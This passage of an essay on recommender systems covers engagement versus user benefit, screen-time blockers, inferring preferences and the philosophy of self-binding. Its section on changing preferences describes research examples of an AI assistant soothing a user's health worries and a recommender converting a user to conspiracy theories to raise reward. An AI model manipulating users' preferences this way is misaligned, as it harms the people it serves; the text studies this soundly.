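average benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this. If the average benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the platform, and both quantities are zero.

### When longer sessions are better, and when they are worse

Suppose W is 1 and a feed of cooking videos has a value of 3, a span of 0.8 and no moreishness. Users watch 5 videos on average and get a benefit of 10. The platform then tries several changes.

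| Feed | Value | Span | Moreishness | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More varied recipes | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Clips that are hard to stop watching | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Recipes padded out over several videos | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the average session. The varied recipes also double the benefit, because people stay interested longer. With the hard-to-stop clips, people still want only 5 videos but watch another 5 before they manage to stop, and the benefit halves. If the platform tested each version on a random group of users and compared session lengths, it would rate all three as equally successful.

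More detailed records of session length would not solve this. Value has no effect on how long people stay once they visit. Span and moreishness affect session length in exactly the same way, so swapping the two would leave the pattern of session lengths unchanged.

A platform that judged the clips a success might make them even harder to stop watching. At a moreishness of 10/11, users would watch 15 items and get no net benefit. Any further increase would make them stay away altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe as going "cold turkey". The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. When only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest when the user gets no net benefit from them.

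Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If value in the original feed rose with moreishness (v̄ = 3 + p), the benefit would climb from 10 to about 11.5 at a moreishness of 0.55. It would then fall to zero at about 0.94, when users would be watching nearly 20 items.

The padded recipes involve no impulsiveness. People watch more because it takes them longer to find out what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement does nearly as well for its users as it could.

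### What a platform can do about it

The obvious remedy is to survey users. Surveys produce far less data than viewing logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn what kind of content a platform has and, from that, how far to trust the logs. If satisfaction falls when a change makes sessions longer, the platform should rely less on session length. It can also compare sessions of different lengths. If span exceeds moreishness, longer sessions are more beneficial beyond a certain length, but if moreishness exceeds span, as it slightly does for the clips, the longest sessions are the worst.

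A platform could also ask people how much they want to watch and compare their answers with how much they do watch. In the model, the gap is p/(1 − p), which is 5 videos for the clips. But minimising the gap would be a poor goal, because it is also zero when nobody visits.

Visits are also informative because, in the model, system 2 always decides whether to open the platform. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of over 20 minutes than after shorter ones, and treats this as a good sign for long-term retention. But the one sec studies suggest that many visits begin with a habitual tap, so a quick return could reflect habit rather than a considered choice. People who use a platform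 heavily may also have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them, whatever they think of the content.

A platform can also test its content by changing its design. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, because it gives people little but doesn't satisfy their wish for content. The parameters of a mixed feed are the weighted averages of its items' parameters. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no value or moreishness and a span close to 1. In the feed of clips, the average session would shorten from 10 items to about 8.6, counting the breaks, and the benefit would rise from 5 to about 6.4. In the feed of varied recipes, the breaks would reduce the benefit from 20 to about 19. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the content is probably moreish.

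Autoplay provides the opposite test. If it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Showing more suggestions also makes it more likely that one will appeal to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. More suggestions also give system 2 a better choice, but the number that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user.

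Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching how many people voluntarily add breaks to their feeds. If that number rises while the platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. Because this test measures the change in take-up, it is less vulnerable to the errors in the gym experiment. If some people add breaks by mistake, they should do so at a similar rate throughout. News reports about phone addiction could also increase take-up, but the platform could allow for that by comparing randomly assigned groups of users who see different feeds.

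### Teaching the algorithm by staying away

Users in this model can only use the feed as it is or not use it, but many people try to change what their feed shows them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that about 47% of the people surveyed clearly described adapting their behaviour to influence what a platform would show them later, while 28% said they did not. In the paper's experiment, people behaved differently depending on what the researchers had told them about the algorithm.

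Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this can succeed. In this model, the algorithm maximizes engagement. The user's system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 determines for how long. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She may want the singer's songs on another evening, so the model treats her wishes as fixed only for the session.

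Suppose she listens to an average of 10 tracks when she accepts the singer's songs and 4 when she accepts calm music, which she always does. If she accepts the singer with probability f, offering the singer brings the platform an average of 10 × f tracks, so calm music is the better offer only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. If she gives in half the time, the platform still gets an average of 5 tracks from offering the singer and has no reason to change.

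The 40% threshold assumes that the platform already knows what kind of listener she is. In practice it has to work this out from her responses, starting from what it knows about other people. If enough listeners share her wishes and refuse the singer often enough, the platform offers them calm music from the start, and they give up nothing. If most listeners want the singer, the platform starts with the singer, and she has to show that she is different. Her best strategy is then either to refuse the singer every time or never to refuse.

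Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Say calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. When she refuses the singer, she gives up 8 now in order to gain an extra 2 on each later occasion. She needs four later occasions to recover the loss, so she has to look at least five recommendations ahead, including the present one. In general, her horizon must exceed

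value of wanted content ÷ (value of wanted content − value of unwanted content)

If she doesn't look this far ahead, she accepts the singer every time and loses 2 each time for as long as she uses the service. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user to its own goals. A more patient listener takes a fixed loss once.

The closer the two kinds of content are in value, the further ahead the user must look, and the harder it is to train away the kind she values less. If the singer's songs are worth 9 to her, she must look ten recommendations ahead, and if they are worth 9.9, a hundred. If they were worth nothing to her, she would refuse them without any foresight.

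In Shirali's model, a single refusal can be enough to identify the listener, because the algorithm has a description of how each type of user behaves and fans of the singer never refuse. Real platforms probably respond more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues had automated TikTok accounts skip every cooking video among 200 recommendations. Cooking still made up 16% of what they saw, compared with 30.5% for accounts that kept watching it. If a platform needed ten refusals before it responded, the listener would give up 80 and need about 40 later recommendations to recover it.

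### Adding a button

Shirali then lets the user send a signal with a little effort, such as by clicking a button to express disinterest. The click brings no direct reward, but the algorithm can use it to identify what kind of user this is.

Pressing the button isn't enough on its own, because a platform that optimizes only for engagement would still offer the singer to someone who pressed it and then listened to 10 tracks. The listener therefore has to keep her acceptance rate below 40%, but she no longer has to refuse every time to show what kind of listener she is. If she accepts just under 40% of the time and loses 0.2 by pressing the button, she gives up about 60% of 8, plus 0.2, which comes to 5. Recovering that takes the equivalent of 2.5 later occasions, compared with 4 if she refuses outright, so the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button helps only if she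 loses less by pressing it than the 3.2 in listening value that it lets her keep.

TikTok's "Not Interested" option works somewhat like this. In the same cooking test, some accounts watched each cooking video and then marked it "Not Interested". Cooking fell to 4.75% of their feeds, a much larger drop than skipping produced. TikTok's algorithm evidently responds to more than viewing, since in Shirali's model these accounts would have kept seeing cooking videos as long as they watched them.

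The option was less dependable over repeated tests, reducing unwanted content more than skipping did in 10 of 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that resumed watching a topic after skipping it saw significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. That may suit someone who has changed their mind, but a lapse can also undo much of the earlier effort. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (*Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, 2026) that a button that doesn't work as promised is a "dark pattern" that violates the European Union's Digital Services Act.

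People also have to know that a button exists. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that "Not interested" was the most effective control on YouTube, but nearly half of the people surveyed had never heard of it.

### Whether a platform receives the signal

A blocker resembles the button in that setting one up takes a little effort, brings no immediate enjoyment and expresses what system 2 wants. Lukoff and colleagues likewise describe using a blocker as delegating a goal to a tool.

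Unlike the button, a blocker can also reduce engagement directly. Shirali assumes that system 2 controls every decision to engage. If habit instead makes the listener accept the singer half the time regardless of her intentions, she can't get below 40%, no matter how far ahead she looks. A blocker could get her below 40% by preventing some of those habitual choices.

The effect on the algorithm depends on what the blocker restricts. Suppose it closes the whole music app half the times she would have used it. Counting the times the app is closed, she now plays an average of 5 tracks if the platform offers the singer and 2 if it offers calm music. The ratio is the same as before, so the algorithm's recommendations don't change.

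Limiting session length works better. Suppose the blocker closes the app after four tracks, and session lengths vary in the way Kleinberg and colleagues assume. The average session falls from 10 tracks to about 3.4 for the singer, but only from 4 to about 2.7 for calm music. The threshold rises from 40% to about 79%, so the listener has to refuse the singer only about one time in five. This works even if the platform doesn't know about the limit, because it responds to the shorter sessions.

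When a blocker keeps someone away entirely, the platform's records show only an absence, which could also mean that the person is on holiday or has moved to a rival service. In the model, even people who have decided against the platform may have done so for either of two reasons, which call for opposite responses. If the content isn't worth their time, the platform should make it more appealing. If it is worth their time but they find it too hard to stop, making it more compelling would drive them further away. Knowing that someone uses a blocker would help the platform tell these two cases apart, since people who are merely bored can stay away without one.

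Some phones can notify an app that it has been restricted. According to Android's developer documentation, the system notifies any app that it suspends. A copy of Android's source code kept by the e Foundation shows that a suspended app can also check its own status and that the tool suspending it can attach further information. Google's built-in limits appear to use this mechanism, since Cermak (2020), in *Add android.intent.action.PACKAGE_UNSUSPENDED_MANUALLY for Digital Wellbeing*, added a related signal for Google's own screen-time tool. But suspending another app requires special permission, so a blocker that only covers the screen would not trigger the notice. The notice also need not include who set the limit or why, and a platform may receive it without using it in its recommendations.

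Apple's developer presentation describes coded tokens that stand in for apps and websites, so that nobody outside a family group can learn which ones the family monitors or restricts. Apple's *Screen Time Technology Frameworks*, an overview for developers, does not mention notifying an app that it has been restricted.

Users may prefer that platforms not know about their blockers. A platform designed to serve users could learn a good deal from this information, but one designed only to increase engagement could use it to win them back. Shirali's algorithm responds to a signal only when ignoring it would reduce engagement.

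Even so, such a platform might have a reason to offer its own limits. Suppose the clips in the earlier example had a moreishness of 0.95. System 2 would expect 19 unwanted videos in each session, so the user would stay away. If a limit reliably ended the session once system 2 wanted no more, the user would come back and watch 5 videos. The same limit would reduce viewing among users who come anyway, so the platform gains only from users it would otherwise lose.

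### What survives without two systems

The strict division between the two systems is a modelling convenience. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose the names to be evocative and don't rely on the psychological theories behind them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, sets out a rival account of self-control, in which a person makes a single calculation in the moment, weighing the expected reward, the effort and the alternatives.

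The central conclusion, that engagement does not reveal benefit, doesn't depend on assuming that the user has two systems. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), one person chooses according to a weighted sum of an item's lasting value and its immediate pull, with no assumption about the nature of either. If the weights are equal, a clip with a value of 1 and a pull of 6 beats a documentary with a value of 4 and a pull of 1, so the person picks the item that does less for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) removes the conflict. Its user always picks the most useful item on offer, yet the paper still has to measure engagement and benefit separately. The padded recipes are another example of engagement differing from benefit without an inner conflict.

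Sudden departures don't require two systems either. If a platform keeps padding its recipe videos, sessions get longer while the value of each video falls, until the videos are no better than the user's alternatives and the user leaves. Shirali's 40% threshold also holds, because the platform compares 4 tracks with 10 × f regardless of why the listener stays for 10 tracks.

The result about foresight is less secure, because it assumes that part of the user can plan a series of refusals and carry them out. If the listener makes a new calculation each time the singer comes up, a plan made that morning may have little effect. Present bias would make refusing even harder. With a β of 0.7, each later gain of 2 feels like 1.4, so she would need almost six later occasions, rather than four, to make up for giving up 8 now.

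The break test is also harder to interpret if the single-calculation account is right. A person may leave at a break only because carrying on takes effort, much as some users of one sec may have turned back because they disliked waiting.

The extra clips are a loss only if they are judged by system 2's preferences, as they are in the long-run perspective. But when people keep a blocker and pay for it, that is evidence that their preferences conflict, even if the conflict isn't between two separate systems.

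## Inferring preferences from use and blocking together

A record of use alone can't distinguish a person whose preferences conflict from one who is content. Suppose two people scroll through the same feed every night. The conflicted user is the person from the earlier example, with a pleasure of 6, a harm of 8 and a β of 0.7. Scrolling is worth 0.4 to them at night. The content user gets the same pleasure and has no present bias, but suffers only 5.6 units of harm, so scrolling is also worth 0.4 to them. Recording more evenings wouldn't help a system tell them apart.

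At noon, the two users value the coming evening of scrolling differently. The conflicted user values it at −1.4 and would gain from a blocker, while the content user still values it at 0.4 and would lose by installing one. A system with records of both the scrolling and the blocker can therefore learn something new, but how much depends on what it assumes about how people choose.

### Working backwards from behaviour

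*Inverse planning* starts with a model of how a person with given wants, beliefs and biases would act. The system then works out which wants, beliefs and biases would have made the observed actions likely. In machine learning, the same approach often goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. The usual model is that people pick the best option apart from random slips:

probability of an action ∝ e^(α × value of the action)

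The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α (alpha) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When α is 0, they choose at random. When α is 5, a person who values scrolling at 0.4 and going to bed at 0 will scroll on 88% of nights.

Temptation pushes people the same way each time, so random slips are a poor model of it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for a form of present bias in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. The simulated person can be naive or sophisticated about this bias, and the program estimates preferences, beliefs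 and biases together.

They tried it on a map of a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route toward the café, but it passes a donut shop and she eats there instead. If she had only wanted a donut, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. Her detour works much like a blocker, since she accepts a small inconvenience to keep a temptation out of reach.

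The program infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut, because she set out for it, but not by much, because she didn't walk past the donut shop. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth didn't know, another possible explanation for her route is that she was heading there and settled for the café. An installed blocker can be similarly misleading about someone's preferences if, for instance, they thought it would only silence notifications.

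In a third example, someone goes to the donut shop twice and once makes Beth's detour to the café. The program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, even though a simple count of choices favours donuts, because a preference for donuts would explain the detour only as a slip. By the same reasoning, installing a blocker once can outweigh several evenings of scrolling, though 59% is not much better than even.

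Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. When 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the town and had gone to the café twice before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who didn't know this, more often suggested a false belief or a plain preference, such as liking one donut branch better than the other. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation.

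On the third example, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the program's 59%, but the margin of error includes an even split. The result is better evidence that people don't just count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone would have answered donuts. Agreement with human judgement also doesn't prove an inference right, and Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard a priority for further work.

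More recent models describe human planning in finer detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of steps a person looks ahead vary from moment to moment. The study used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 55% for a standard model, and 72% of the time in the overtaking task, compared with 63%.

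Kim and colleagues point out that many combinations of wants and planning could produce the same behaviour, so any method of inferring wants from behaviour needs an assumption about planning. They assume that a person wants the same things whether planning two steps ahead or ten. A method that applied this to a feed would be assuming, rather than finding, that late-night scrolling is a failure of foresight. Better predictions would not show that the assumption was true, just as predicting that a smoker will smoke does not show what the smoker values.

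### Why more data does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so a lack of data can't be the problem.

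Even then, any reward function at all is compatible with the behaviour. The proof is short, because one can always imagine a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. For someone who installs a blocker at noon and taps past it at night, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

- They want nothing in particular and would act this way regardless.
- They want exactly what they do at each moment, which is the blocker at noon and the feed at night.
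- They want the opposite of everything they do and get every choice wrong.
- They want to sleep, and at night they give in to temptation.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that already describes the behaviour needs almost no extra code to express any of the first three explanations. The temptation explanation needs more code because it also has to specify how strong the bias is, when it operates and which temptations it affects.

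Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even distinguish a want from its opposite. Suppose we start with any sensible account of a person's wants and biases, then reverse both the wants and the planner, the part that turns wants into actions, so that it pursues the new wants as badly as it pursued the old ones well. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour, and written as a program it is longer by little more than two minus signs.

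Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanations are much more complex, because human biases are intricate and people often disagree about what is rational. The data don't rule out the possibility that a person hates everything they choose. People reject it because of background beliefs about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

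Observing a person's reasoning might in principle help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is better. An observer could tell which from her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step represented.

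In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest *resource rationality* as a better starting assumption than simplicity. It assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and that many apparent errors are therefore shortcuts. This gives more weight to decisions that someone has thought about for longer, which would usually favour setting a blocker over tapping on a feed. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of this idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. Resource rationality is also a normative assumption itself, because adopting it means deciding in advance which choices are more likely to be mistakes.

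A narrower form of the problem remains even if the β–δ model is correct. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any values of β and δ, some set of wants explains a person's choices exactly. The two scrollers at the start of this section are a simple case.

Economists try to solve this by finding something that changes the later consequences of a choice but not its immediate pleasure. An early meeting might add 1 unit to the next day's harm. At night, the conflicted user, with a β of 0.7, would feel this as a loss of 0.7, while the content user would feel it as a loss of 1, so they would now behave differently. But a third person might be impatient but not present-biased, with a β of 1, a δ of 0.7 and the same harm of 8. The meeting affects this person's choice at night exactly as it affects the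 conflicted user's. At noon, though, the impatient person still looks forward to scrolling and has no use for a blocker.

Abbring and colleagues find much the same difficulty in their models. Observed choices can give a precise estimate of β multiplied by δ, but usually only a poor estimate of each one separately. They suggest that people's willingness to restrict their own future choices may be more informative. As of 2020, they knew of no one who had formally used this willingness in models of this kind.

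### What a choice between menus adds

Gul and Pesendorfer's model, which treats temptation itself as harmful, uses such restrictions differently. In the model, a person first chooses a *menu*, or set of options, and then chooses an option from it. Someone has a *preference for a smaller menu* if they would rather face {bed} than {bed, feed}, which a standard chooser never would.

In the model, each option has a value u, which is how good it seems when the person chooses the menu, and a pull v, which is how tempting it will be later. Then

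value of a menu = highest u + v on the menu − highest v on the menu

Suppose bed has a u and a v of 0, and the feed has a u of −1.4 and a v of 1. The menu {bed} is then worth 0, {feed} is worth −1.4, and {bed, feed} is worth −1, because the person expects to resist the feed, but with effort. If the feed's v were 2, {bed, feed} would be worth −1.4, the same as {feed} alone, because the person would expect to give in. An observer who could offer all three menus would learn both that the person feels tempted and whether they expect to resist. Installing a blocker reveals only that the person prefers {bed} to {bed, feed}.

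This is more than an observer could learn from nightly use alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including whether they would install a blocker. A person who gets every choice wrong would also choose the wrong menu.

Even without such odd cases, the observer has to decide whether the person is mistaken at noon or at night. Someone who forgets at noon how much they benefit from the feed in the evening leaves the same log as someone who gives in to present bias at night. The blocker is good evidence that the person's wishes at noon and at night conflict, but the observer needs an assumption from outside the log to decide which wish to correct.

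### How far a blocker should move the estimate

A system can at least estimate how likely it is that a given user is conflicted. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a platform's heavy users are conflicted and half are content, and that two hours of use a night is equally common in both groups. Knowing that a user spends two hours a night on the platform then leaves the odds that they are conflicted at 1 to 1. If 40% of conflicted users and 5% of content users install a blocker, an installation multiplies those odds by 40 ÷ 5, or 8. The probability that the user is conflicted rises from 50% to 8 in 9, or about 89%.

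That result depends heavily on the 5% figure. The gym experiment showed that many people accept a commitment they have no clear reason to want. If 20% of users who are content install a blocker through carelessness, curiosity or a wish to please someone, an installation only doubles the odds of conflict, bringing its probability to 67%.

| Probability that the user is conflicted | If 5% of content users install a blocker | If 20% of content users install one |
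|---|---|---|
| User installed a blocker | 89% | 67% |
| User did not install one | 39% | 43% |

The absence of a blocker is weak evidence in both cases, because 60% of conflicted users don't install one.

A repeated choice can make up for a noisy first one. Suppose that after a month the phone asks everyone with a blocker whether to keep it, and that 80% of the conflicted users and 20% of the content ones say yes. A yes makes the odds that a user is conflicted four times as high. Even if careless installation is common, the odds rise from 2:1 to 8:1, which brings the probability back to 89%.

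The inference also depends on how common conflict is among heavy users. If only one in five were conflicted, installing a blocker would raise the probability that a user is conflicted to only 67%, even if the rate of careless installation were 5%. A platform could estimate these rates by interviewing a random sample of its users, but deciding which answers count as conflict would require a normative assumption.

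### Mistakes a learning system could make

Training only on people who have blockers is a likely mistake, because they provide the clearest evidence. With 1,000 users and the first set of numbers, 200 conflicted and 25 content users install one. A system trained on those 225 people would estimate that 89% of users are conflicted, when the true figure is 50%. Treating everyone else as content would also be wrong, since 300 of the other 775 users are conflicted. These 300 may also be tempted by different things, so what the system learns from people who know their weaknesses may not apply to people who don't.

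The records can also be unrepresentative, because a recommender usually learns only from what happens inside its own app. If a blocker keeps a user off the app on 20 nights out of 30, the app records the 10 nights when they scrolled and nothing from the nights when they kept to their limit.

A system could also count each override as new evidence that the person prefers the feed. A person installs a blocker once but may override it every night, so after a month the system could have 30 choices for the feed and one against it. It would be making the same mistake as the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the host refills the bowl of chips because the guest emptied it.

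Bayesian reasoning doesn't prevent this error if the system treats related events as independent. Suppose conflicted users override a soft blocker on 60% of nights on average, and content users who installed one by mistake do so on 90%. One override multiplies the odds that a user is conflicted by two thirds (60 ÷ 90), so the probability falls only from 89% to 84%. Treating ten overrides as independent evidence would reduce it to 12%.

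But the ten overrides may all have the same cause. For example, 60% of conflicted users might override their blocker every night because it is too weak to stop them, while the other 40% never do. If 90% of content users also override every night and 10% never do, overrides after the first provide no further evidence, and the probability of conflict is still 84% after ten nights. A system would learn more from what the person does with the blocker afterwards.

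A confident system could make the opposite mistake by taking the decision away from the user. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system designed to satisfy an irrational person's preferences does better, by its own measure, if it takes control of the person's behaviour. If a platform estimated an 89% probability that a user was conflicted, it might lock the feed at ten for all similar users, including the roughly one in nine who were content with their use.

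### When the system changes what people want

So far, the system has only had to discover fixed preferences, but a recommender also affects preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

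Carroll and colleagues model this conflict by giving a person a different reward function in each state of mind, whereas in the β–δ model only the weight on the future changes. If the conflict is a bias, a learning system can correct for β and arrive at one set of preferences, but if the person's preferences have changed, the system has two sets and no automatic reason to favour either.

In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each moment does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have a similar incentive.

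A feed could undermine a blocker in this way without anyone intending it. If videos joking about lack of sleep made viewers care less about their bedtime, and some viewers then deleted their limits, a system rewarded for viewing time would learn to show more of these videos. Its later records would show users who had removed their blockers and were content with the feed. The system would estimate these users' preferences correctly, but only because it had changed those preferences.

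Having the system plan over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow forms of influence, but the system can still favor clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight goals that designers might give a system and find a serious flaw in each.

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
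| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people to do better than that |
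| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits almost no action |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits no action at all |

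A system that optimises real-time reward serves the preferences the person has at night, while one that optimises initial reward serves those they had when they installed the blocker. The economists' long-run perspective is a form of privileged reward. ParetoUD allows a system to act only if no version of the person would have preferred it to do nothing. This is close to the cautious rule that a change is an improvement only if all of a person's selves prefer it. Neither rule settles the case of the feed, because the person's selves disagree about it.

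The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designers know every preference a person might have and how each could change. This assumption strengthens the negative result, because it means better data would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since even without a theory of how to do it, people often manage to help friends whose wishes change.

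### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes partly from treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, and these determine how a preference should carry over to a new situation. Suppose two people block the same feed at ten at night, one to sleep before work and the other because the feed makes them envy their friends. Their logs may be identical, but the first may be happy to scroll on a Saturday morning and want to avoid late-night podcasts too. The second may feel just as bad on Saturday and have no objection to podcasts. A system that has only learned "dislikes the feed after ten" will probably be wrong about one of them.

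They also criticise the usual way of representing preferences, which scores each action and adds up the scores. This method can't represent the preference behind an ordinary time limit, that half an hour is fine and two hours is too much, unless the description of each moment includes how long the person has already been scrolling. Scores also force every pair of options into a ranking. Someone who alternates between late-night chats with friends and a full night's sleep may have no settled view of which matters more, and a system that assumes a complete ranking could misclassify this as bias or noise.

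One remedy is to aim for what a person would prefer if they were better informed and had thought harder, which is close to a reflective preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when people are learning about themselves or correcting a mistake, but not when their values really change, because the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. A student who blocks a gaming forum and later takes up game design as a career hasn't necessarily corrected an error.

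Their alternative is to judge an AI assistant by the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It still uses preferences as evidence, but satisfying them is not its only aim.

This leaves much of the inference problem unsolved, since an assistant that serves someone's values still has to find out what they are. It does suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices. A phone could prompt users to say what a new limit is for. Their answer might be wrong, or given only because it sounds respectable, but the system could check predictions based on it. For example, someone who says the limit is for sleep before work should want it less on holiday.

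## Ulysses and his crew: which wish has authority

Knowing why someone set a limit helps predict when they will want it, but does not settle whether the limit or a later, conflicting wish should prevail. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture, Pelc uses a story from Homer to put this problem to his graduate students. He asks them how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

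In the story, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast. If he begs them to release him, they must tie him tighter. He passes on the order, hears the song and begs. The crew tighten the ropes, row on, and untie him once the song is out of earshot.

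Three phone users can serve as test cases, because their blockers work in the same way but their situations differ:

- The sleeper blocks video after ten at night in order to get more rest, and taps past the blocker at eleven.
- The penitent feels guilty whenever she isn't working, so she blocks every game, film and social app. On Sunday she lifts the block to watch a film with her sister.
- The quarreller blocks a friend's messages in the middle of an argument, and wants to unblock them the next morning.

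Most people would probably side with the blocker in the sleeper's case and with the override in the other two users' cases. A good answer to Pelc's question should either agree with these judgments or give a reason not to, and it should depend on something a shipmate could find out.

### The wish a person identifies with

On Frankfurt's account, the crew should follow the desire Ulysses wants to be moved by. He disowned the wish to join the Sirens before he had it. The sleeper is in much the same position, wanting at noon not to be moved by the wish for one more video. Justice Everywhere's *What I Really, Really Want*, a blog post about nudging, includes Frankfurt's higher-order preferences among the plausible accounts of what people truly prefer. It argues that ideas like autonomy and authenticity depend on some such account.

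But the penitent also disowns a desire, the desire to rest. If disowning a desire takes away its authority, she should act on her guilt and let her sister watch the film alone.

The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A desire about desires is still only a desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't settle which desire is the person's own. Watson proposed distinguishing what people value from what they merely want. His example is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent's face with the racket but sees nothing good in doing it.

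This helps with the quarreller, who may see nothing good in losing her friend, but not with the penitent, who sincerely thinks work is worth more than rest. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people can wholeheartedly do something they don't think is best, simply because they love doing it. Some late-night viewers may be like this and feel no inner struggle.

*Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, defends Ulysses's order differently, by treating it as a plan. People act on plans as well as on beliefs and desires, and a plan is supposed to settle what to do so that the question doesn't reopen with every change of desire. Holding Ulysses to his order then respects the person who made it, rather than just letting one of his desires overrule another. This is a fair reply to Watson, but it covers only plans that were rational to make, so someone still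 has to judge whether the penitent's plan was rational.

Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, argues that an impulse can have better reasons behind it than a person's considered judgement. In *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000), she describes Emily, who is convinced that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and sad in the programme and one day quits on impulse, still believing that she is making a mistake. But the unhappiness that led her to quit was a response to things that made the programme wrong for her, which she had not taken into account when she judged that she should stay.

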